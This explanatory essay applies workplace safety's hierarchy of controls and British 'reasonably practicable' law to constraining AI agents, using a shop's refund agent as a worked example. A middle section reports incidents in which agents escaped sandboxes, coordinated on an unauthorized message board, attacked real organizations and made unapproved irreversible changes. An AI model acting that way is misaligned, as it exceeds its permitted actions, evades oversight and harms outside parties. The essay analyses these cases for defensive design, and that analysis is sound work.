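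This advantage shrinks as a constraint becomes more complicated. A virtual machine contains far more code than one person can read closely, and testers mostly find the kinds of fault they thought to look for. The advantage also depends on the developer carrying out the check. In several of the 2026 failures, nobody tested a boundary that could have been tested in minutes, or nobody followed up an early warning.

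### Copies of the same model

If 1,000 shops each employ a different clerk, a swindler whose story fools one clerk in a thousand will probably cheat about one shop. But if the shops all rent the same model instead and give it similar prompts, a story that works on one agent will probably work on many of them, perhaps on the same afternoon.

Some evidence suggests that copies of a model fail alike. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 separately reached a real company's systems. The model eventually recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason.

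Copies can also help one another. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they set up an unauthorized message board and used it to share discoveries. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the research groups METR and Redwood Research focused their analysis on this collaboration, although OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. With a shared message board, one agent can pass a successful method to all the others, so the formula for independent exposures no longer applies.

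But copies do not always act alike. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents read the message board, wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical, and took no part in it.

Constraints also have shared flaws, because many companies use the same sandboxing tools and a flaw in one tool affects every company that uses it. Software makers can usually repair such a flaw and test the repair, which is harder with a model's tendencies. Still, the fourth premise supports the ranking less than the other three do. It matters more for a developer who plans to use one copy of a model to check another.

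### Evidence from workplaces

Workplaces have used the hierarchy for decades, so researchers can compare how its levels affect injury rates. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 safety measures. They concluded that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when the controls required no "decision-to-use" by anyone at the workplace.

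Hospital needles illustrate why constraints are ranked above behavior. In two studies, hospitals trained their staff to use safer needles and then removed the old ones. Needlestick injuries fell by 80% in one study and 51% in the other. An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safer devices but left the old ones available, and injuries fell by only 22%. The hospitals used different devices, so leaving the old needles available may not explain the whole difference.

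Equipment for lifting patients had a similar problem. At one medical center, mobile lifts and a policy of minimal manual lifting had no measurable effect on injuries, and staff rarely used the lifts.

One study tested both a safer box cutter and a 15-minute training session as ways to keep young workers from cutting themselves while opening boxes. The cutter roughly halved the odds of an injury, and the training lowered them by 9%. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence.

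Training sometimes worked well. Swedish telephone repair workers who took nearly eight hours of driving lessons had 40% lower odds of an accident over the next two years. But training in safe lifting had no measurable effect on about 4,000 US postal workers.

The review has several limits:

- The search for studies ended in July 2015, and the reviewers rated 42% of the measures as low-quality evidence.
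- They found almost no studies of administrative controls in their narrow sense of company policies and procedures. (They counted training separately.)
- For engineering controls, they found only limited evidence of a small effect after more than three years.
- The advantage of controls that need no decision is less consistent than the needle studies suggest. In studies that measured injuries repeatedly over time, the pooled odds of injury were 0.55 times the earlier level for controls that workers had to use actively and 0.58 times for those that worked by themselves, which is practically the same.

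The category of engineering controls was also broad. It included tree-cutting machines that replaced chainsaws, which is substitution, and double gloves for surgeons and new uniforms for firefighters, which NIOSH would call protective equipment. The review therefore supports changing equipment over changing people, but it does not test the order of all five levels.

The finding about leaving old devices available is probably the most useful one for agents. A developer who gives an agent a safe delivery-status function but leaves the shell connected has made the same mistake as the Texas hospital. The sizes of the effects don't carry over to agents, because a 15-minute session with a box cutter has little in common with training a model on thousands of examples, and the hospitals' staff had no reason to search for a way around a safety needle.

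### Whether a high level means a good control

The first objection is that a control's place in the hierarchy does not show how well it works. Liberati and colleagues raise it in the hospital study described earlier. The four clinical teams planned 42 controls, of which 35 were administrative, a type the hierarchy ranks as weak. Six were engineering controls, and one was a substitution, in which a hospital switched from three types of clot-prevention pump to one standard type.

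The researchers suggest that the hierarchy may be a poor guide for hospitals, rather than that clinical teams are bad at designing controls. In their view, the hierarchy ignores the fit between a control and its hazard. If patients come to harm because staff do not know a procedure, teaching the procedure addresses the cause, and new equipment may not.

The hospitals' aims make this more plausible. Two of the teams wanted staff to recognize and treat dangerous conditions sooner, and one of these teams worked on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A barrier can stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug, but it can't make her notice an unusual case of sepsis. The sepsis team trained its nurses to recognize the unusual signs and put the necessary equipment on a special trolley. Both measures count as administrative, and it is hard to think of a barrier that could replace them.

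Constraints on agents are likewise good at stopping harmful actions but bad at producing helpful ones. A $50 limit does not protect the customer with the burning heater, because the harm would come from what the agent left out of its reply.

However, Liberati and colleagues classified the controls that teams had planned and did not measure their effects. The study shows that hospitals choose many administrative controls, but not that those controls work as well as barriers would. To show that the ranking is wrong, a study would need to compare a barrier with a rule against the same hazard and find that the rule worked better. The box-cutter study made that kind of comparison and found weak evidence in favor of the barrier.

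The objection does show that a developer has to check whether a control fits the problem before considering its rank. There is no reason to prefer a constraint to a sentence in the prompt if only the sentence addresses the problem. Liberati and colleagues still see some use for the hierarchy as a list to brainstorm from, which may help a team that would otherwise think only of training.

### Agents that look for gaps

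The hierarchy developed around hazards, such as saw blades, that do not look for ways past a barrier. A capable agent with a difficult task, however, may test every part of its sandbox. If so, evidence from factories could overstate how reliable barriers are against AI agents.

In the summer of 2026, three organizations each reported a case in which agents acted against real outsiders during a test of how well models can hack.

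| Organization | Boundary | What happened to it | Safeguards missing at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access | Agents breached it through a shared internal service | Monitoring of the models' reasoning, and the safeguards used in public products |
| Anthropic | Test environment that was supposed to have no internet access | A misconfiguration left the connection open from the start | Misuse classifiers and real-time monitoring |
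| AISI | Limits on what agents could do on the internet | AISI deliberately left internet access open | Misuse classifiers and real-time monitoring |

In OpenAI's case, the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to get out.

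People had also missed chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the service rebuilt and restarted the tests, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet.

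Anthropic looked for similar incidents in 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. Claude had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. So Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, at least at first.

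AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, and 17 of these came from Claude Mythos 5. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. The sandbox separating the agents from AISI's other systems held, but this is weak evidence of its strength because no agent tried to break out. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it.

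The Anthropic and AISI cases support using constraints. Each organization relied on the model to restrain itself on the open internet, and in some runs it did not. AISI now writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that description because it sells the model. The description also fits some runs better than others, since one newer model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 did not.

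If we call every failed constraint a poor one, no evidence could count against constraints. It is fairer to call OpenAI's constraint poor only if someone could have identified its weakness beforehand. By July, OpenAI could have, because agents had already used the same service to reach the internet in May. The first escape is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox and did not know about the flaws. A reviewer might still have objected to giving an offline sandbox access to an online service.

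The second premise therefore needs correcting. A constraint works whether or not the model is inclined to cause harm, but it can fail if the model is skilled enough. The same sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may not contain the next one.

Some constraints depend on skill much less than others. An agent on a computer with no network connection has nothing to attack, but if it can send requests to a complicated service, any flaw in that service may be a way out. This is also a reason to rank elimination above engineering controls for agents. OpenAI might have avoided the problem by copying the necessary packages into each sandbox in advance, though this would have been less convenient when an agent needed an unforeseen package.

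The case is also evidence that behavior matters. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company later tested how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Using the harness and system prompt from the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI does not say how much of the reduction came from each.

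A reduction of that size would be very valuable. Over 1,000 exposures, it would cut the chance of at least one attempt from near certainty to 9.5% (the first and last rows of the table of exposures). Restraint in the model also protects the sandbox, because fewer agents search it for flaws.

The tasks also added to the pressure. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. AISI also found that mistakes in some of its prompts had made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. An evaluator can reduce this pressure by removing impossible tasks or by giving the agent an acceptable way to stop.

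### Layers that fail together

If one control can fail, the obvious remedy is to add another. For two controls, A and B, the chance that both fail is:

```
P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) x P(B fails, given that A has failed)
```

Suppose the model's training fails against 1% of attacks and a network rule fails against 5%. If the failures are independent, the rule still fails against 5% of the attacks that get past the training, so both fail against 0.05% of all attacks, or one in 2,000. If the rule always fails when the training does, both fail against 1% of attacks, and the rule adds no protection beyond the training.

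The failures of the two controls are often partly correlated. In ordinary work, an agent rarely tests the network rule, so the rule may appear very reliable. When training fails, the agent may start looking for a way around the rule. If training fails against 1% of attacks and this search raises the rule's failure rate from 5% to 50%, both controls fail against 0.5% of attacks, ten times as many as multiplying 1% by 5% predicts. A developer who multiplies failure rates from normal operation will therefore be too optimistic. She needs to measure how well the second control works after the first has failed, for example by testing the sandbox with an agent told to escape.

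*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to training and other alignment methods. It compares seven methods against seven ways they can fail, and points out that combining methods with identical weaknesses would provide no extra protection.

Anthropic's incidents show how one mistake can defeat several layers of control, in this case a network boundary, a trained model and a set of classifiers. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the test environment was offline, so neither noticed the open connection. The prompt repeated the mistake, which gave the model a reason to treat real companies as fictional and weakened its restraint. Anthropic had also left out the classifiers that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the model's full ability and considered this safe in a sealed environment. It says those classifiers would have blocked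 what the model did.

OpenAI and AISI had coupled their layers in a similar way. Both switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, which left only the remaining controls to prevent harm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be generous, because the company has improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. But even a less sensitive monitor would have been useful, because a flaw in the package service would not have disabled it.

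A developer can't make two controls fully independent, but she can choose controls that fail for different reasons. A second copy of the model adds less protection than a fixed refund limit, because a misleading email can fool both copies but has no effect on the limit. Two network filters add less protection if both run on the same server. OpenAI has now adopted a version of this principle. It says it has built network controls so that a break-in at one sandbox or supporting service does not, by itself, open a path to the internet.

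### The ranking that survives

The ranking gives the order in which to try controls against a particular hazard. The developer first lists the controls that would reduce that hazard. She should prefer controls that work whatever the model outputs and, among constraints, those that leave the agent nothing to attack over those it can probe. This preference is strongest when the agent will encounter the hazard many times and a single failure would be serious.

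A constraint should rank above trained behavior only if it is in place and someone has tested it against an agent at least as capable as the one it will hold. An untested boundary that exists mainly in a prompt or a contract, like the offline environment in Anthropic's tests, should count for very little. The developer should also add controls from lower levels where they fail for different reasons than the boundary does, and keep them running even when she trusts the boundary.

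No constraint is available for the email from the customer with the burning heater, so the ranking gives the shop no reason to treat training as second best there. The shop should choose the model that handles such emails most reliably.

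## Choosing controls: how much safety for how much usefulness

According to the ranking, the shop should consider removing the refund tool before considering limits on it. Removal is safer, but employees would have to issue every refund, and the ranking doesn't settle whether the extra safety is worth the extra work. British law has had a test for this kind of decision since 1949, and much of it can be applied to agents.

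### "Reasonably practicable" in British law

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect people so far as is "reasonably practicable". The courts have given little guidance on what this means. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, relies mainly on an older case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road.

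In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith described the owner's decision as weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner can leave the measure out only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, explains how this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the company must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to pay for one that costs somewhat more than it saves.

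HSE has no formula for "gross", but it allows costs to exceed benefits by more when the risk is larger. In its two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly proportionate.

For an agent, the sacrifice includes lost work as well as money. Work is lost when CaMeL blocks a harmless task or an overcautious model refuses one. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts any savings a measure brings from the sacrifice, so a developer weighing up a sandbox should deduct the time users save by answering fewer permission prompts.

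HSE settles most cases by comparing an employer's controls with recognized good practice rather than by calculation. Agents are too new for much good practice to exist. For a new technology, HSE expects employers to follow whatever good practice applies and then consider what more they can do. But a strict measure doesn't become compulsory just because a few organizations have adopted it. For example, Microsoft gives each agent's programs their own microVM, but a small company would not have to do the same if the cost were grossly disproportionate to its risk.

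The test has limits as a model for agents. According to SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and it came before the 1974 act. The act also protects people's health and safety, not a shop's finances. When the shop risks only its own money, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. The stricter test makes more sense for harm to customers, because the shop saves money by leaving out a control while the customers bear the risk.

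### Feasibility in the United States and Europe

OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* advises American employers to select the controls that are "the most feasible, effective, and permanent". OSHA puts engineering solutions first and includes elimination and substitution among them.

OSHA considers it essential to ask workers whether a control is feasible before choosing it. In a worksheet, OSHA adds that employers should ask how the control would affect job performance. The shop should ask the employees who would take over the refunds, because they know how many customers have a valid claim for more than $200.

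Employers should also use interim controls while they prepare permanent ones, and promptly adopt any control that is easy and inexpensive, even if the hazard is small. For example, the shop could disconnect the refund tool today and reconnect it once a developer has written the session cap.

The EU AI Act sets a similar order for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures for the risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it must give information to the organizations that deploy the system and, where appropriate, train them.

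These steps resemble the three steps for machine designers in ISO 12100, but they don't clearly separate constraints from trained behavior. Since training a model is part of developing it, a provider could argue that refusal training belongs to the first step, though under the dependence test refusal training would be an administrative control.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The shop's agent would probably fall outside them anyway, because the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products.

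### Official advice on agents

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C says that developers may never fully fix prompt injection because language models don't separate commands from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command.

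He recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the model. The attacker could then do as much damage as they could with direct access to the agent's tools. Safeguards should mainly be deterministic software outside the model, and buyers should beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

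David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails the shop can't issue refunds, so the agent shouldn't be able to either while it handles his email. Taken literally, the rule means the agent shouldn't have the refund tool. A $200 cap is a compromise that lets anyone who writes in try to get up to $200 without an employee's involvement. If the owner would be unhappy to put that on the shop's website, the cap is probably too high.

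In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether to drop a low-value task before automating it.

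The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval for actions where an error would cause serious harm, such as deleting critical records. Until standards mature, organizations should put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent much like the shop's sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The company connects an outside scheduling tool to it without reviewing the tool's access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the tool can therefore keep using the agent's old permissions and then reach neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds. The session cap avoids part of this problem because it checks every refund when the agent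 requests it.

The guidance is less helpful for choosing between controls. It puts "do-not-do" rules, which could be sentences in a prompt, in the same list as limits that the agent can't override, and doesn't rank them. Its restriction to low-risk tasks is also very strict, and an agent that reads customer records and pays out money would probably not qualify.

It can also be hard to recognize a low-risk task in advance. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The risk came from what the assistant could change in the booking system, even though booking a class sounds harmless.

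The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, distinguishes two things that a developer can limit. An agent's action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. The shop could give its agent a small action-space and a lot of autonomy, for example by letting it decide how to handle complaints but giving it only read-only database access and a $200 cap.

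IMDA accepts that when there are many agents, people can't continuously oversee all of them. It recommends requiring human approval only at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. If an employee approves 200 refunds in ten minutes and rejects none, the approval step probably provides no protection.

GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* sorts controls into three tiers, which are those a team can't waive, those it should adapt sensibly, and those that are good to consider. For prompt injection from malicious websites, the top tier includes both a structured search service instead of raw web pages, which is a substitution, and a filter that tries to detect injections but will miss some. The tiers therefore rank controls by necessity, not reliability, and a team still has to work out what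 each control depends on. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) introduced the framework behind these tiers. The framework reserves its strictest treatment for agents with more capabilities and lets low-risk systems proceed with fewer checks.

### Five questions for each ability

The official advice and the British test suggest five questions for a developer to ask about each of an agent's abilities:

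- How bad is the worst likely harm, and can anyone undo it?
- Can a fixed rule describe the harm?
- How often does the agent need the ability?
- Who can supervise it, and would they notice a mistake?
- How likely is the agent to receive hostile input?

A developer can sometimes make an action reversible, for example with the one-day hold on refunds mentioned earlier, but a delay can't help once the agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger.

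A rule often covers only part of a harm. With refunds, code can limit the amount, but the model has to judge the claim.

Frequency matters because removing a rarely used ability makes the agent only slightly less useful. If customers ask for an address correction twice a month, an employee can make each change in a few minutes. The agent then doesn't need to be able to edit addresses in the database, and without that ability, no email can trick it into redirecting a parcel.

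Supervision depends on the reviewer's time and knowledge. An employee can carefully review five large refunds a day, but not 400. A shop with no staff on duty at night could let the agent answer questions overnight and hold the refunds until morning.

The failure rate a developer should use depends on whether the agent is exposed to hostile input. Tests on past cases give a fair estimate for an agent that reads only text from the shop's own staff, but not for one with a public inbox.

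The table applies the questions to four abilities of the support agent. The frequencies are invented.

| Ability | Worst likely harm | Can a rule describe it? | Use per month | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds | Large loss of money | The amount, but not whether the claim is true | 4,000 | Session cap in code, with the model judging each claim |
| Look up orders | Another customer's address leaks for good | Yes | 7,000 | Restrict every search to the verified customer |
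| Correct an address | A parcel goes to a thief | Partly | 2 | Remove the ability |
| Answer product questions | Dangerous advice | Hardly | 1,500 | A well-trained model, tested on similar questions |

### A worked example

The shop can compare three ways of handling refunds by estimating the monthly cost of each. The figures below are invented, and a real shop would need to use its own.

The agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, and 4,000 of them involve a refund. Ten tasks contain hostile instructions, and the model obeys 2% of these, so an attack succeeds once every five months on average. If nothing outside the model limits refunds, each successful attack costs $500,000. Each task the agent passes to an employee costs $8 in staff time. A $200 session cap would send 300 tasks a month to employees.

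```
cost = attacks x success rate x loss per success
       + tasks passed to staff x $8

Behavior alone:   10 x 0.02 x $500,000 +     0 x $8 = $100,000
$200 session cap: 10 x 0.02 x $200     +   300 x $8 =   $2,440
No refund tool:   0                    + 4,000 x $8 =  $32,000
```

The cap is by far the cheapest choice. Relying on trained behavior alone would cost more than using no agent and paying employees $80,000 to handle all 10,000 tasks.

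Removing the tool instead of capping it would cost another $29,600 in staff time and save $40 in losses, a cost 740 times the benefit. That looks grossly disproportionate by any standard, so the shop can reasonably stop at the cap, an engineering control, even though elimination ranks higher.

The result depends heavily on how much a successful attack costs. The cap costs $2,440 a month in total, and relying on trained behavior alone costs 0.2 times the loss per attack, so they break even at a loss of $2,440 / 0.2 = $12,200. Below that, the cap no longer pays for itself.

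Just below that point, the British test would lead to a different decision from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At $10,000 per incident, the cap prevents $1,960 of losses a month and costs $2,400 in staff time, so a cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But if the harm were to someone's safety, a cost about 1.2 times the benefit would hardly be grossly disproportionate, and an employer would probably have to adopt the cap.

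The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Behavior alone | $200 session cap | No refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $2,440 | $32,000 |
| An incident costs $5,000 | $1,000 | $2,440 | $32,000 |
| 0.1% of attacks succeed | $5,000 | $2,402 | $32,000 |
| 100 hostile tasks a month | $1,000,000 | $2,800 | $32,000 |
| Each passed task also costs $20 in lost goodwill | $100,000 | $8,440 | $112,000 |

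The cap remains the cheapest choice in every row except the second. In the last row, removing the tool costs more than relying on the model, because 4,000 customers a month have to wait for an employee.

A better model could also make the cap unnecessary, if fewer than about one attack in 2,080 succeeded and the other figures stayed the same. But writing the cap is much less work than showing that a model is that reliable. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the developer would need to run about 6,200 realistic attacks without a single success, and attackers could still invent new ones.

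Once the cap is in place, better training adds little protection against this loss. Halving the success rate from 2% to 1% saves $50,000 a month without the cap and $20 a month with it. The shop could then choose its model mainly for how well it treats customers.

Almost all of the cap's cost is staff time, which suggests that a $200 cap is too strict. If a $1,000 cap sent only 50 tasks to employees, the total cost would fall to $200 + $400 = $600 a month.

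A higher cap is riskier if an attacker finds a trick that works every time. A hundred such emails would cost the shop $100,000 under the $1,000 cap, compared with $20,000 under the $200 cap. After 148 such emails in a month, even the $200 cap would cost more than removing the tool, so the shop would still need the daily limit mentioned earlier.

The average loss can also mislead a small business. With trained behavior alone, the shop has about an 18% chance of losing $500,000 in any month, and about a 91% chance of at least one such loss within a year. If a single loss would bankrupt it, the owner has good reason to pay more for protection than the average loss alone would justify.

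The calculation covers only one hazard. The cap has no effect on whether the agent reveals a customer's address, a hazard that needs its own estimate and control. People are also most likely to get figures like the invented 2% wrong, so the shop should check whether its decision would stay the same if the rate were ten times higher or lower, as it does in this example.

### Controls that people switch off

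The calculation assumes that the cap stays on. Experience in factories suggests that people often disable a barrier that gets in their way.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports on 940 questionnaires from workplace safety experts in Germany. The experts estimated that workers had permanently disabled 14% of protective devices in metalworking companies and temporarily disabled another 23%. The researchers also studied 202 actual cases of tampering. They found that certain jobs on some machines were impossible with the guard in place, and that operators rated the added danger of tampering lower than inspectors did.

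According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), people also disabled safety devices on many newer machines, often because there was no safe way to set up or troubleshoot the machines.

A later survey by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) asked 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that respondents estimated safeguards were disabled, at least some of the time, on 27.2% of machines. The figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. The first survey counted devices and the second counted machines, so their results can't show a trend. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports that such tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year in the country, some of them fatal.

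People seem to disable a safeguard more often the more it hinders them. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently disabled movable guards, which someone has to open and close. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work.

Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the tampering. Where superiors tolerated it, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Production pressure might explain part of this gap, since it could make both superiors and workers more willing to bypass a guard.

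Users of coding agents behave in much the same way, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have replaced approving every step with a different kind of supervision, which works only if they notice when the agent goes wrong.

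Suppose the shop's manager turns off the $200 cap one day in 20 to clear a backlog of large refunds. On those days the shop relies only on the agent's behavior, and the average monthly cost rises from $2,440 to about $7,300. If the cap were off more than about 30% of the time, removing the refund tool would be cheaper. The looser $1,000 cap, at $600 a month, would also be safer than a $200 cap that is sometimes off, if the manager never had a reason to turn off the looser one.

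The shop can reduce this temptation by providing a safe way to do the unusual job. For example, the manager could issue large refunds from her own account without changing the agent's limit. This is like giving a machine a slow, safe mode for clearing faults. If someone has to raise the limit, the harness can restore the original limit after an hour and notify the owner.

Respondents to the DGUV survey favored similar measures. Asked what helps most to prevent tampering, 72.4% chose "intelligent safeguards", which include control systems that detect when someone has disabled a guard, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment from management. Both are easier to arrange for software than for a press, because the harness can record every change to its settings.

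### When trained behavior can carry most of the load

The worked example also shows when a constraint is not worth its cost. If a successful attack cost the shop only $5,000, relying on the model would be the cheapest of the three choices. Many uses of agents involve even smaller harms. For example, an agent that drafts product descriptions for an employee to edit might occasionally write a clumsy sentence, which the employee can delete. A strict rule about wording would probably cause more trouble than it prevented.

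Trained behavior should also be the main control where no rule can describe the harm, as in the earlier example of the dangerous heater or when an agent has to stay civil with an angry customer.

Sometimes a constraint is possible in principle but not in practice. Anthropic writes that it designed auto mode for this situation, where the model's own defenses have to make up for missing limits on its environment. A developer who can't sandbox an agent should use the most reliable model available, but this does not make the remaining risk acceptable.

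In the hardest cases, the potential harm is serious, the input is hostile and there is no usable rule. David C would advise the shop to consider not using a language model at all. The shop should first ask what would happen to the same email without the agent. The customer with the burning heater might write at two in the morning and get no answer until the office opens. Even a model that occasionally misses such an email could be safer than an inbox that nobody reads overnight. The shop could also have the harness send every customer an automatic reply with an emergency number, which works even when the model overlooks the danger.
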